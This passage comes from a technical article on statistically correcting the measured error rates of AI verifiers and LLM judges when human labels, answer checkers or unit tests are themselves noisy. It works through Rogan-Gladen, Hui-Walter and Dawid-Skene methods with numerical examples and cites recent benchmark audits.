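The equations assume *conditional independence*: among truly correct outputs, the verifier is as likely to accept one the annotators mislabeled as one they labeled correctly, and the same holds among wrong outputs. Without this assumption, a wide range of results is possible even when the error rates are known. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations on Evaluation* (2025), a study of diagnostic models, calculates a best case, in which model and labels agree as often as their separate error rates allow, and a worst case, in which they disagree as often as possible. Under the same approach, the verifier's apparent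 acceptance rate for correct outputs ranges from 80% to 100% when half of the outputs are correct, and from 29% to 100% when 5% are.

The correction also becomes unstable as labels approach chance. When h₁ and h₀ are close, the two columns contain nearly the same mixture, and the formulas have to magnify a small difference between them, along with its sampling error. Choi and colleagues show that the variance of the corrected share of correct outputs grows in proportion to 1/(h₁ − h₀)². The estimate of v₁ suffers too. With 10,000 outputs and label error rates that the auditor knows exactly, its approximate 95% intervals are as follows:

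| Accuracy of labels in each class | Half of outputs correct | 5% of outputs correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | ±0.8 points | ±2.6 points |
| 90% | ±1.2 points | ±12 points |
| 70% | ±2.9 points | ±36 points |
| 60% | ±5.9 points | ±76 points |

In practice the auditor has to estimate h₁ and h₀, for example by giving annotators outputs whose correctness experts have already established. A test on 400 wrong outputs would determine an h₀ of 10% only to within about 3 points. If half of the outputs are correct, an error of 2 points in h₀ leaves the estimate of v₁ between 88% and 92%. If 5% are correct, assuming an h₀ of 8% gives a v₁ of 68%, and assuming 12% gives an impossible 157%. Choi and colleagues point out that labelling more of the verifier's outputs does not remove this uncertainty. Their experiments treat multiple-choice answer keys as the truth, so they do not test the correction for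 human error.

### Correcting a judge with labels taken as truth

A different correction has become common in evaluations that use a model as the judge. There the aim is to find π, the accuracy of the model that wrote the answers, and the judge's errors are a nuisance to remove. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

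π = (q − v₀)/(v₁ − v₀)

The judge's acceptance rate q comes from a large test set, and v₁ and v₀ come from a smaller calibration set with human labels. A judge that accepts 90% of correct and 30% of wrong answers would accept 60% of the answers from a model whose true accuracy is 50%. The formula recovers 0.3/0.6 = 50%.

Lee and colleagues treat the human labels as ground truth and leave disagreement between annotators to future work. If the labels contain errors, v₁ and v₀ are only the apparent acceptance rates. When the calibration and test sets have the same share of correct answers, the formula returns r, the share that annotators would have labelled correct. It corrects the judge's errors but not the annotators', so its estimate for the hard problems above is 14% instead of 5%.

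The result is worse when the two sets differ. Lee and colleagues recommend the formula for this case in particular, because a judge's acceptance rates for truly correct and truly wrong answers may stay the same while the share of correct answers changes. Apparent rates do change with that share, as the earlier table shows. Suppose that half of the calibration answers are correct and that the labels are right 90% of the time in each class. If judge and annotators err independently, the formula yields these estimates, however good the judge is:

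| True accuracy on the test set | Share that people would label correct | Estimate from the corrected judge |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 42% | 37.5% |
| 60% | 58% | 62.5% |
| 80% | 74% | 87.5% |

Scoring models with noisy labels shrinks the differences between them, but correcting a judge with those labels exaggerates the differences. In one simulation, Lee and colleagues keep the test accuracy at 50% and vary the calibration set's accuracy from 25% to 75%. Their estimator is unbiased throughout because the simulated labels are perfect. If the labels were right 90% of the time, it would give 65% when the calibration accuracy is 25%, and 35% when it is 75%. The uncorrected judge would give 60%, which is closer to the truth in both cases. The remedy is to invert the label errors in the calibration set first, then use the resulting v₁ and v₀ in the formula.

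Other judge corrections also depend on the labels. *Prediction-powered inference* takes the judge's average score on the test set and adds the average of human label minus judge score on the calibration set. Chen and colleagues prove that for large samples it has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen formula. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the judge's error rates and the model's failure rate together, keeping the error rates within a range that the human labels make plausible. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods, and by up to about 30% when the error rates could vary with the judge's confidence. Both methods estimate the average human label more precisely, so if the labels are biased, the narrower interval is more likely to miss the true accuracy.

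This matters most when the result decides whether a model is safe to release. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that certifies a model if its failure rate is below a limit, allowing for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. The test keeps the probability of certifying an unsafe model below a chosen level, such as 5%. But suppose the true failure rate is 10%, the limit is 8%, and annotators miss 30% of failures but never mark a good output as a failure. The labels then imply a failure rate of 7%, and with enough data the test will almost always certify the model.

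Even with perfect labels, correcting a judge may not reduce the amount of human labeling needed. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Only 6 of the 56 pairings would have needed fewer human labels to calibrate the judge than to check a random sample of answers directly. On MMMU-Pro, which adds images, none would have. GPT-5.5 accepted 84.4% of the correct answers on MMMU-Pro but also 40.2% of the wrong ones. The correction divides by the difference between these two rates, which multiplies the sampling variance of the judge's acceptance rate by about five.

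### When the auditor trusts no label

So far, the auditor has known the labels' error rates or assumed that they are zero. With one verifier verdict and one label per output, the two-by-two table gives three independent proportions, but there are five unknowns: π, v₁, v₀, h₁ and h₀, so the auditor needs a second population of outputs or another rater.

In 1980 the biostatisticians Hui and Walter showed that two imperfect tests are enough if one applies them to two populations with different rates of disease. Each population supplies three proportions, and the second adds only one unknown, its own share of sick people, so there are six equations and six unknowns. For a verifier, the two populations could be an easy and a hard set of problems, such as the two in the running example:

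| | Easy set | Hard set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that the verifier accepts | 0.55 | 0.235 | 0.315 |
| Share with the label "correct" | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Covariance of verdict and label | 0.14 | 0.0266 | |

Let D be the difference between the two sets' shares of correct outputs. The first difference, 0.315, equals (v₁ − v₀)D, and the second, 0.36, equals (h₁ − h₀)D. Each set's covariance equals (v₁ − v₀)(h₁ − h₀)π(1 − π), where π is the share of correct outputs in that set. Dividing each covariance by 0.315 × 0.36 cancels the error rates and leaves π(1 − π)/D², which is 1.235 for the easy set and 0.235 for the hard set. Solving these two equations gives shares of 50% and 5%, so D is 0.45. The gap v₁ − v₀ is then 0.315/0.45 = 0.7. Since the verifier accepts 55% of the easy set, v₀ is 0.55 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.2.

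The equations have a second solution, with "correct" and "wrong" swapped. To exclude it, the auditor must assume that the verifier accepts correct outputs more often than wrong ones. The method also requires that errors be independent within each class, that the two sets have different shares of correct outputs, and that error rates be the same in both sets. The last requirement is doubtful when one set contains easy problems and the other hard ones. If the verifier accepted 25% of wrong outputs on the hard set instead of 20%, the calculation would give 97% for h₁ instead of 90%, because it would attribute the effect of the verifier's extra errors to better labels.

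*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applies the method to machine-learning classifiers. For cases with only one population, the paper proposes splitting it in two by statistical clustering. The two groups must still differ in their share of correct outputs, and each rater's error rates must be the same in both. An auditor without trusted labels can't easily check this.

With three raters, one population is enough. They supply seven independent proportions, and there are seven unknowns: π and two acceptance rates for each rater. The verifier can be one of the three, so an auditor needs only two independent labels per output, as with numerical ratings. The model dates from a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene. The usual fitting method starts with a guess, such as the majority verdict on each output, and uses it to estimate every rater's error rates. These rates then give a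 new probability that each output is correct, with more weight on reliable raters, and the two steps repeat until the estimates settle. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, caution that a limited number of repetitions may not find the best fit.

The Dawid-Skene model needs no second population, but the two annotators and the verifier must err independently within each class. Suppose half the outputs are correct and the annotators always make the same mistakes. The model will fit their labels perfectly by treating them as the truth, and its estimates will be that the verifier accepts 83% of correct outputs and 27% of wrong ones. These are the uncorrected rates, so paying for a second label has not improved the estimates.

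Model raters often violate the independence assumption. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tests it by simulating judges that have the same error rates as the real ones but vote independently, given the gold label and the item's difficulty. The paper then compares the simulated majority's accuracy with the real majority's. The panel of nine judges was worth only about two independent votes.

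Repeated verdicts from a single judge are even less independent. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) therefore lets the judge's probability of acceptance vary between outputs of the same class. The model does not require gold labels if the judge accepts correct outputs much more often than wrong ones. By the paper's own account, results obtained without them depend more on the model's assumptions than results from methods that use a random sample of gold labels.

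### Calibration against noisy labels

Some verifiers give a probability of correctness instead of a verdict. Such a verifier is *calibrated* if, for example, 80% of the outputs it gives an 80% probability are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error*, the average absolute difference between the stated probability and the share of outputs with that probability that are correct. To estimate it, auditors group outputs with similar probabilities and compare each group's average probability with its share of correct outputs.

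If a share m of the outputs in a group is truly correct, the share labeled "correct" is h₀ + (h₁ − h₀)m. With labels that are right 90% of the time, a perfectly calibrated verifier would appear overconfident. Only 86% of the outputs it rates at 95% would be labeled "correct", as would 14% of those it rates at 5%.

Hanada and Futami correct this by replacing each label G, coded as 1 or 0, with (G − h₀)/(h₁ − h₀). In the example, a label of 1 becomes 1.125 and a label of 0 becomes −0.125. Neither value is meaningful for a single output, but their average in the 95% group is 0.86 × 1.125 − 0.14 × 0.125 = 0.95. When the error rates are unknown, they estimate the rates with either the Dawid-Skene model or the Hui-Walter method, using high-scoring and low-scoring outputs as the two populations for Hui-Walter.

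The correction matters more when the auditor also adjusts the verifier. Fitting the verifier's probabilities to the noisy labels would compress those probabilities to between 10% and 90%, so a user who accepts only outputs rated at 95% or more would accept none. Best-of-n would return the same answers, because the order of the scores would not change.

Hanada and Futami tested such adjustments on classifiers for four tabular datasets, with simulated annotators. On an income dataset, the average calibration error was 6.6 points before adjustment. Fitting group averages to the noisy labels raised it to 9.2, while fitting them to corrected labels reduced it to 0.8. On a medical dataset, however, using corrected labels to fit a simpler adjustment, which rescales all the probabilities with one parameter, increased the error from 10.7 to 12.1 points.

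They also used photographs that three people had each classified, and compared the results with the dataset's original labels. Fitting a model's probabilities to the average human response reduced the apparent calibration error from 2.8 to 0.45 points but increased the error against the original labels. Using corrected labels instead raised the apparent error to 4.3 points but reduced the error against the original labels, so an auditor with only the human responses would have chosen the wrong adjustment.

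The method assumes that annotators' error rates within each class do not depend on the verifier's score. This is unlikely if the same outputs are difficult for both the annotators and the verifier. Suppose annotators are wrong on 10% of outputs overall but on only 2% of those that the verifier rates at 95%. If 95% of that group is correct, 93.2% will be labeled "correct", and correcting that figure with the overall error rate gives an estimate of 104%, which is impossible. To avoid this, the auditor needs separate label error rates for different ranges of the score, which requires enough trusted or repeated labels in each range.

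## Unit tests and checkable answers as cleaner labels

Trusted labels are easiest to get where a computer can check the output. It can test whether a program returns the expected results on every one of a set of *unit tests*, or whether the answer to a maths problem matches the answer key. An auditor can label thousands of outputs this way and compare the verifier's scores with the labels. These labels still contain errors, but rerunning the check gives the same errors, and they are often mostly wrong passes or mostly wrong failures.

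### What execution removes and what it leaves

A test suite applies the same checks to every output, and a program that behaves the same way on each run gets the same verdict each time. Execution therefore removes annotators' stable tendencies (u), such as strictness, and their momentary inconsistency (m) from the label error. Item difficulty (h) remains, and now depends on the tests as well as the output.

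Suppose the task is to find the median of a list of numbers, and all three tests use lists with an odd number of entries. A program that sorts the list and returns the middle entry passes, although it is wrong for most lists with an even number of entries. It passes every time the tests are run, so an auditor who treated two runs as replicate labels would find perfect agreement, estimate a flip rate of zero and make no correction for label errors. Answer checkers make repeatable errors too. Gupta and Joshi describe one that accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the correct number is 10,000 or larger.

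A second suite with different tests is a better replicate than a second run of the same suite. But the two suites can share mistakes, for instance if both take their expected results from the same faulty solution. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of Python problems, were wrong.

Labels that depend on running time are an exception, because they can change between runs of the same program. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, ranked programs by speed against a fixed list of human solutions. When they reran unchanged code on machines busy with other work, its rank moved by an average of 41 percentage points. The variation was small on separate machines that isolated each run. Repeated runs are therefore useful for labels such as "fast enough", and for programs that finish close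 to a time limit.

### The Preference Proxy Evaluations data

*Preference Proxy Evaluations* (PPE), the benchmark by Frick and colleagues that also contains the Chatbot Arena votes, includes 81,760 checkable answers, 32 for each of 2,555 prompts. The prompts come from five older benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (Python programming) and IFEval (following instructions). Each benchmark's own checker labels the answers to its prompts as correct or incorrect.

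All 32 answers to a prompt come from the same language model, one of four in the study. A reward model therefore has to tell apart similar texts with naturally occurring mistakes, as it does in best-of-n. With 32 labels per prompt, an auditor can also calculate every error rate within prompts.

Frick and colleagues discarded prompts on which all the answers were right or all were wrong, because a reward model can't make a better or worse choice among them. They also dropped most prompts with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct answers, partly to exclude multiple-choice questions on which a model had guessed the correct answer after nonsensical reasoning. The remaining prompts mostly have between 4 and 28 correct answers out of 32. An error rate measured on these prompts may not hold for very easy or very hard ones.

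The filter can also concentrate label errors. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 32 times, but in six of them writes the answer in a form the checker rejects. The prompt appears to have 26 correct answers and stays in the data, whereas with a perfect checker the filter would have removed it. If the reward model prefers one of the six rejected answers to one of the 26 accepted ones, the benchmark counts an error, although both answers are right.

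### Answer checkers mostly reject correct answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often this happens by testing three rule-based checkers on answers to four sets of maths questions and one set of general science questions. The reference labels came from GPT-4o, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the answer key. On 1,000 examples, Cohen's kappa between its judgements and human judgements was 0.93.

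The table shows *recall*, the share of correct answers that each checker accepted, for answers from one strong reasoning model:

| Checker | Math | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Maths average | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% | 58% |
| HuggingFace | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% | 47% |

A checker's false-reject rate is one minus its recall. The checkers rejected 7% to 14% of correct maths answers on average, and about half or more of the correct science answers in two of the three cases. Recall was also lower for answers from stronger models, which can solve harder problems with more complicated answers.

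*Precision*, the share of accepted answers that were correct, was at least 0.99 on the maths problems. The checkers could still have accepted more than 1% of the wrong answers. If 90% of answers are correct and a checker accepts 90% of those, it can accept 8% of the wrong ones and still have a precision of 0.99. An auditor who wants to correct a verifier's error rates needs the false-accept rate, the share of wrong answers that were accepted, which depends much less on how many answers are correct.

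The rejected answers were often equivalent to the key, but recognizing this required some mathematics or context. For example, one key gave an angle as π/4 and the model answered 45°. Others were rejected for trivial reasons. In an example from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), the key listed four pairs of numbers, and the model gave the same four pairs but put each in its own box. A strict checker rejected the answer, while two other rule-based checkers accepted it.

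The choice of checker and its settings can therefore matter as much as the problems. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the key. The auditors constructed these rewrites, so the figures don't show how often checkers wrongly reject a model's ordinary answers. But an auditor can easily run two configurations on the same outputs and examine the answers on which they disagree.

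For a learned verifier, these mistakes mainly distort the false-accept rate. Almost every answer with the label "correct" is correct, but the label "wrong" also covers correct answers that the checker rejected. Take the earlier verifier that accepts 90% of correct and 20% of wrong answers. If the checker never accepts a wrong answer and its mistakes are unrelated to the verifier's, the measured false-accept rate is as follows:

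| Recall of the checker | 20% of answers correct | 50% correct | 80% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 21% | 25% | 35% |
| 86% | 22% | 29% | 45% |
| 47% | 28% | 44% | 68% |

As with human labels, the distortion is greatest on easy problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected answers were correct. A fairly good checker could produce a similar share. If 80% of answers are correct, and the checker has a recall of 86% and rejects every wrong answer, 36% of the answers it rejects will be correct.

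A language model can recheck the answers that a checker rejects. On Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four maths sets for the checkers, Huang and colleagues passed every answer that the HuggingFace checker rejected to a small model trained to compare answers. Recall rose from 88% to 98%, and precision fell only from 98.8% to 98.0%. This step improves the labels and takes little extra compute, although the added model can make some of the same mistakes as the verifier under audit.

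The reference in this study was agreement with the answer key, so the study does not show whether the key was right. An auditor has to check the key separately, for example by re-solving a random sample of problems.

### Test suites mostly accept wrong programs

Unit tests tend to err in the opposite direction because they try only a few of the possible inputs. MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, has about three tests per task. Its extension MBPP+, which PPE uses, adds about 105 automatically generated tests per task. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) had a small language model write 16 programs for each task and ran both sets of tests on them. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the additional ones.

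Zhang's figure of 15.3% is the share of programs passing the original tests that were wrong. Gupta and Joshi's summary could give the impression that it is the false-accept rate, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. If the original tests never reject a correct program, Zhang's figure corresponds to a false-accept rate of about 6% when 30% of all programs pass, and about 19% when 60% pass.

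Some of the programs that fail the additional tests are correct. Zhang examined a later pool of 2,821 programs from the same model that had passed the original tests and failed the additional ones. Of these, 1,342 (47.6%) were wrong under written rules that a human adjudicator approved. Others had failed because an additional test was faulty, used an input that the task didn't allow, expected a different convention or ran into a time or memory limit.

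The two figures cannot reliably be multiplied to estimate the share of programs passing MBPP that are wrong. The 47.6% comes from programs that the model wrote during further training, and the product, about 7%, is well below the 13.7% that Zhang gets by adjusting the first figure, 15.3%, for known faults in the tests. The gap shows how much the estimate depends on the pool of programs and on the rules for excusing a failure. In the later pool, the share of programs that were really wrong fell from 68.8% under Zhang's first rules to 47.6% as the adjudicator recognised more faults in the tests.

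The disputed programs are also far from independent, because a few tasks with faulty tests can supply hundreds of them. When every task counts equally, the average share of really wrong programs rises to 81%. Allowing for this clustering, Zhang gives the 47.6% a 95% interval of 36.4% to 60.5%. An estimate from 66 independent programs would be about as precise as this one from 2,821. An auditor who wants a narrower interval needs more tasks, since more programs for the same tasks would add little precision.

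Because of this clustering, a small trial can find most of the weak tests. The 16 trial programs exposed gaps in the original tests for 77 of 250 tasks. When the model later wrote more programs for these tasks, 45.9% of those that passed the original tests failed the additional ones, compared with 2.1% on the remaining 173 tasks. A single average error rate would be wrong for both groups, so an auditor should estimate the rate separately for each and be cautious about tasks with few passing programs in the trial. If a task has four passing programs and none fails the additional tests, that result is still consistent with a true failure share of up to 60%.

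The share of wrong programs among those that pass also depends on which model wrote them. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) compared language models of different strength on HumanEval and MBPP. It used the original tests to accept programs and the extended tests to decide whether those programs were correct. Weaker models had a larger share of accepted programs that failed the extended tests.

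Part of this pattern is arithmetic. Suppose the tests accept every correct program and 10% of wrong programs, whichever model wrote them. If a model is right 80% of the time, about 2% of its accepted programs are wrong. If it is right 30% of the time, about 19% are. Weak models may also write wrong programs that are harder to detect, but the pattern doesn't prove it. Because the share of wrong programs among accepted ones depends on how often the model is right, an auditor should not carry that share over from one model to another. The false-accept rate is a safer starting point, but the auditor should still check it on the new model's programs.

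### More tests can introduce new errors

Chambon and colleagues added tests to programming-contest problems that already had human solutions labelled as correct or incorrect. For each problem, a language model wrote ten programs that generate inputs. The researchers sampled 15 candidate tests from each program and kept those on which the human solutions agreed on the output.

In a comparison on 257 problems, the added tests reduced the average share of incorrect solutions that passed from 8.27% to 2.11%. But on 134 of the problems, fewer known-correct solutions passed than before. The average share of known-correct solutions that passed fell from 99.99% to 89.98%.

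Chambon and colleagues point out that a new failure can have several explanations: the test may be invalid, the solution may have had the wrong label, or the problem may be unsuitable for automatic testing. If all the original labels were right, the added tests exchanged one kind of error for another. Whether this helps depends on the share of correct outputs. Applying the averages to a pool of programs gives these results:

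| Share of programs correct | "Correct" labels that are right, before | After | "Wrong" labels that are right, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 69% | over 99% | 99% |
| 50% | 92% | 98% | over 99% | 91% |

When 5% of programs are correct, the added tests greatly improve the "correct" labels and do little damage to the rest. When more than about 38% are correct, for example half, the tests add more label errors than they remove.

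If the new failures instead exposed solutions that had been mislabelled from the start, the added tests improved the labels in both cases. An auditor can check which explanation is more common by examining a random sample of the solutions labelled correct that newly failed. Chambon and colleagues handled this ambiguity by removing doubtful tests, solutions and whole problems, which left 2,723 of 12,275 problems (22%). The remaining problems probably have much better labels, but they may also be unusually easy to test.

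The same trade-off occurs in larger software projects. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which language models wrote new tests to repair weak suites, and 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

Existing tests can also be too strict. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks, a system has to fix a reported problem in a real software project, and tests determine whether it succeeded. According to Epoch AI's 2026 page on the benchmark, OpenAI published an audit in February 2026 of 138 of the benchmark's tasks, chosen because models often failed them. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

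This percentage applies only to the tasks OpenAI selected, and faulty tests are one reason models fail. If none of the other 362 tasks had faulty tests, the share for the whole benchmark would be about 16%. The true share could be higher, but a sample of failures alone isn't enough to estimate it.

Tests in the same benchmark can also be too lenient. Gupta and Joshi report another audit in which the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks accepted at least one solution known to be wrong. The auditors had searched for such solutions, so the figure is the share of tasks whose tests can be passed by a wrong solution, not the share of ordinary wrong solutions that pass. Neither percentage can be used in the correction formulas, which require the share of correct outputs that fail and the share of wrong outputs that pass.

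### Checking a correction with two test suites

The original tests give each code output a noisy label that is easy to obtain, and the extended tests give it a much better one. Human labels rarely come in such pairs. An auditor can use the pairs to check whether a statistical correction works, with the extended tests as the reference. If the correction is sound, applying it to the noisy labels should give about the same verifier error rates as the extended tests.

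Stroebl and colleagues used the original and extended tests in these roles to find out how much repeated sampling can improve weak models, not to evaluate a correction. They note that the errors would not have shown up if they had used the original tests both to select the programs and to grade them.

A study of corrections could follow these steps:

1. Collect programs for several hundred tasks, run both suites on each program and record the verifier's decision.
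2. Divide the tasks at random into a calibration half and a test half.
3. In the calibration half, measure how often the original tests accept programs that the reference counts as correct (h₁) and as wrong (h₀).
4. In the test half, measure the verifier's error rates against the original tests alone, and correct them with h₁ and h₀ by matrix inversion.
5. Compare the corrected rates with those measured against the reference.

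All programs for a task must go into the same half. If the study split them individually, the same gaps in a task's tests would appear in both halves, and the correction would look more reliable than it would be on new tasks.

The auditor also has to decide what counts as passing the reference. Under the usual rule for MBPP+, a program must pass both the original and the additional tests. The original tests then accept every program that the reference counts as correct, so h₁ is 1 by construction. Zhang used only the additional tests, so the original tests can reject a program that the reference accepts.

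An invented example shows what the comparison could reveal. Suppose 40% of programs pass both suites, and the original tests accept 15% of the others. The verifier accepts 85% of the programs that pass both suites and 30% of the rest. The table gives its acceptance rate for correct programs under three conditions:

| Condition in the test half | Against the original tests | After correction | Against the reference |
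|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier's errors are independent of the tests' errors | 75% | 85% | 85% |
| As above, but calibration tasks gave an h₀ of 10% | 75% | 81% | 85% |
| The verifier accepts 60% of the wrong programs that pass the original tests | 80% | 93% | 85% |

In the first case, the correction recovers the reference result exactly. In the second, it removes only part of the error, because the calibration tasks happened to have better tests. In the third, wrong programs that pass the original tests also tend to pass the verifier. The correction assumes they don't, so the corrected figure is further from the reference than the uncorrected one.

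The auditor can extend the comparison by running 3, 10, 30 and 100 tests per task. This would show how quickly the measured error rates settle and whether the correction gives the same result for each number of tests. If the rates are still changing between 30 and 100 tests, the extended suite is probably missing errors too.

An auditor can also add errors of a known form. In a study of training, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) reversed individual test results, all the results of one program, the results of one test for every program in a group, or all the results in the group. An auditor could apply these four patterns at the same average error rate to check whether the correction's confidence intervals are wide enough when errors cluster, as they do in real test suites.

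Even a successful comparison shows only that the correction reproduces the extended tests' verdicts. If half of the programs that pass the original tests but fail the additional ones are actually correct, as in Zhang's later pool, then 44.5% of the programs in the example are correct, not 40%. The auditor should therefore have people examine a sample of these programs before treating the extended tests as ground truth.

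### From code to open-ended answers

Verifier errors are worth studying on code even if the verifier will mainly judge essays or advice, because unit tests can label dozens of answers per prompt, including the few with the highest scores. Human ratings of that many answers would be expensive and would mix differences in taste with mistakes. An auditor therefore has the best chance of seeing on code whether a verifier's errors cluster by prompt or a correction fails because of shared mistakes.

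Correctness is also related to other kinds of quality. Stroebl and colleagues compared programs that passed all the tests with wrong programs that passed only the original ones. For all the models, the wrong programs were less readable on every measure, such as naming conventions, comments and line length. A verifier that detects errors in code may therefore respond partly to features that also matter in other texts.

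A program can pass every test and still be slow, hard to maintain or different from what the user wanted. Stroebl and colleagues classify computer proof checkers for mathematics as perfect verifiers because a proof that passes is certain to be valid, but Gupta and Joshi add that the checker certifies only the formal statement, which may not express the problem its author had in mind. For an open-ended request, a program can check much less of what makes a response good.

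Verifier errors also differ between tasks that are all checkable. Frick and colleagues published the accuracy of 15 reward models and model judges on each of PPE's five benchmarks. Across these 15 verifiers, accuracy on MATH has a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on MMLU-Pro but only about 0.10 with accuracy on MBPP-Plus. The second figure is imprecise with so few verifiers, but individual results point the same way:

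| Verifier | MATH | MBPP-Plus | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5, with one of two prompts | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

InternLM2-7B-Reward was the most accurate of the 15 at recognising answers that followed instructions and the least accurate on code, where it did worse than chance. An auditor who measured its errors only on code would have rejected the best verifier for instruction following. Since accuracy on one checkable task can be such a poor guide to accuracy on another, it is unlikely to be a precise guide to accuracy on tasks without checkable answers, such as writing a letter of condolence.

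Correctness and human preference can also diverge. Frick and colleagues trained versions of one language model with nine different reward models and had the public vote on the results. A reward model's accuracy on human votes predicted the resulting language model's popularity better than accuracy on checkable answers did. When they adjusted the public's votes for style, accuracy on human votes became slightly less predictive, while accuracy on checkable answers remained equally predictive. Checkable answers may therefore be a steadier guide to quality apart from presentation.

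Plesner and colleagues gave a language model verifier the code and the tests, asked it whether each test would pass, and scored its predictions by running the tests. This resembles using a judge to grade an essay against a list of criteria, but they warn that errors in predicting test results may not resemble errors in judging such criteria.

Experiments on code are therefore more useful for testing correction methods than for estimating error rates to use elsewhere. If a correction fails to recover the result of a stronger test suite under controlled conditions, there is little reason to trust it with human ratings, where the outcome is harder to check. Even after a correction succeeds on code, the auditor still has to estimate the label error rates and the verifier's errors again on the open-ended answers.

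## When the verifier and the gold label make the same mistakes

Every correction so far has assumed that the verifier and the labels err independently. But a summary with an invented quotation may mislead both the rater and the verifier. The covariance between score and label then gains a second term:

Cov(S, G) = b·Var(T) + Cov(e, d)

In the running example for numerical ratings, b = 1, Var(T) = 1, Var(d) = 0.5 and Var(e) = 0.4. If the two errors have a covariance of 0.2, the covariance between score and label rises from 1 to 1.2, and the observed correlation rises from 0.690 to 1.2/√(1.4 × 1.5) = 0.828. The true correlation is still 0.845, but Spearman's correction with the correct reliability of two thirds gives 0.828/√(2/3) = 1.014, which is impossible for a correlation.

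A perfect verifier would have a correlation of only 0.816 with these labels. The flawed verifier scores higher because it also predicts some of the raters' mistakes. Independent label noise shrinks every verifier's correlation by the same factor, but shared error raises the correlation of verifiers that make the same mistakes as the raters, so it can rank a worse verifier above a better one.

In terms of correlations,

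r(S, G) = r(S, T)·√λ + r(e, d)·√(1 − r(S, T)²)·√(1 − λ)

The last term is zero if either the verifier or the labels are perfect, and it matters most when both are poor.

An auditor can't rely on an impossible value as a warning. The reliability usually comes from a second rater, and an output that misleads the verifier and one rater will often mislead another rater too. Suppose again that half of the label error variance comes from outputs that mislead every rater, so that the estimated reliability is 0.833. The true correlation is 0.845 and the true error variance is 0.4 in every row of this table:

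| Cov(e, d) | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation | Estimated Var(e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.690 | 0.756 | 0.600 |
| 0.1 | 0.759 | 0.832 | 0.432 |
| 0.2 | 0.828 | 0.907 | 0.248 |
| 0.3 | 0.897 | 0.983 | 0.048 |

The verifier looks worse when raters share mistakes only with one another, and better when it makes the same mistakes too. The two effects cancel at a covariance of about 0.12, but the auditor cannot tell this from the scores and labels. All the corrected values look plausible, even the last, which makes a mediocre verifier seem almost perfect.

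The distortion is larger among answers to the same prompt, because their true quality varies less. With a within-prompt Var(T) of 0.25 and a Cov(e, d) of 0.2, the observed correlation is 0.645, which is above the true value of 0.620 even before any correction.

### Pass/fail verdicts

For two-way verdicts, let x be the verifier's error rate, y the labels' error rate and z the share of outputs on which both are wrong. The verifier alone is wrong on a share x − z and the label alone on a share y − z, so they agree on

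1 − x − y + 2z

*The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) discusses this equation, which comes from earlier work by Platanios and colleagues. The equation requires no assumptions about probability and holds for any set of outputs.

Suppose that the verifier is 85% accurate and the labels are 90% accurate. The share z can be anything from 0 to 10%, so agreement can be anything from 75% to 95%:

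| Both wrong | Agreement | Accuracy inferred by assuming independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 81% |
| 1.5% (independent errors) | 78% | 85% |
| 5% | 85% | 94% |
| 7.5% | 90% | 100% |
| 10% | 95% | 106% |

If an auditor knows only that the verifier agrees with 85% of the labels and that 90% of the labels are correct, the verifier's accuracy could be anywhere from 75% to 95%.

The figure of 1.5% for independent errors comes from multiplying the overall error rates, which Corrada-Emmanuel shows is a mistake when those rates differ between correct and wrong outputs. Suppose that half of the outputs are correct and that the verifier and the annotators accept all of those. The verifier also accepts 30% of the wrong outputs, and the annotators independently accept 20%. The overall error rates are still 15% and 10%, but the verifier and the annotators are both wrong on 3% of all outputs, twice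 the product of those rates. An auditor checking for dependence should therefore compare the errors separately for correct and wrong outputs.

Hard problems can have a similar effect within one class. Gupta and Joshi report a verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. If an annotator had the same rates and judged each response independently of the verifier, both the annotator and the verifier would reject about 12% of the correct responses in an equal mix of the two groups. Multiplying their average rates would give only 6%.

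### Where shared errors come from

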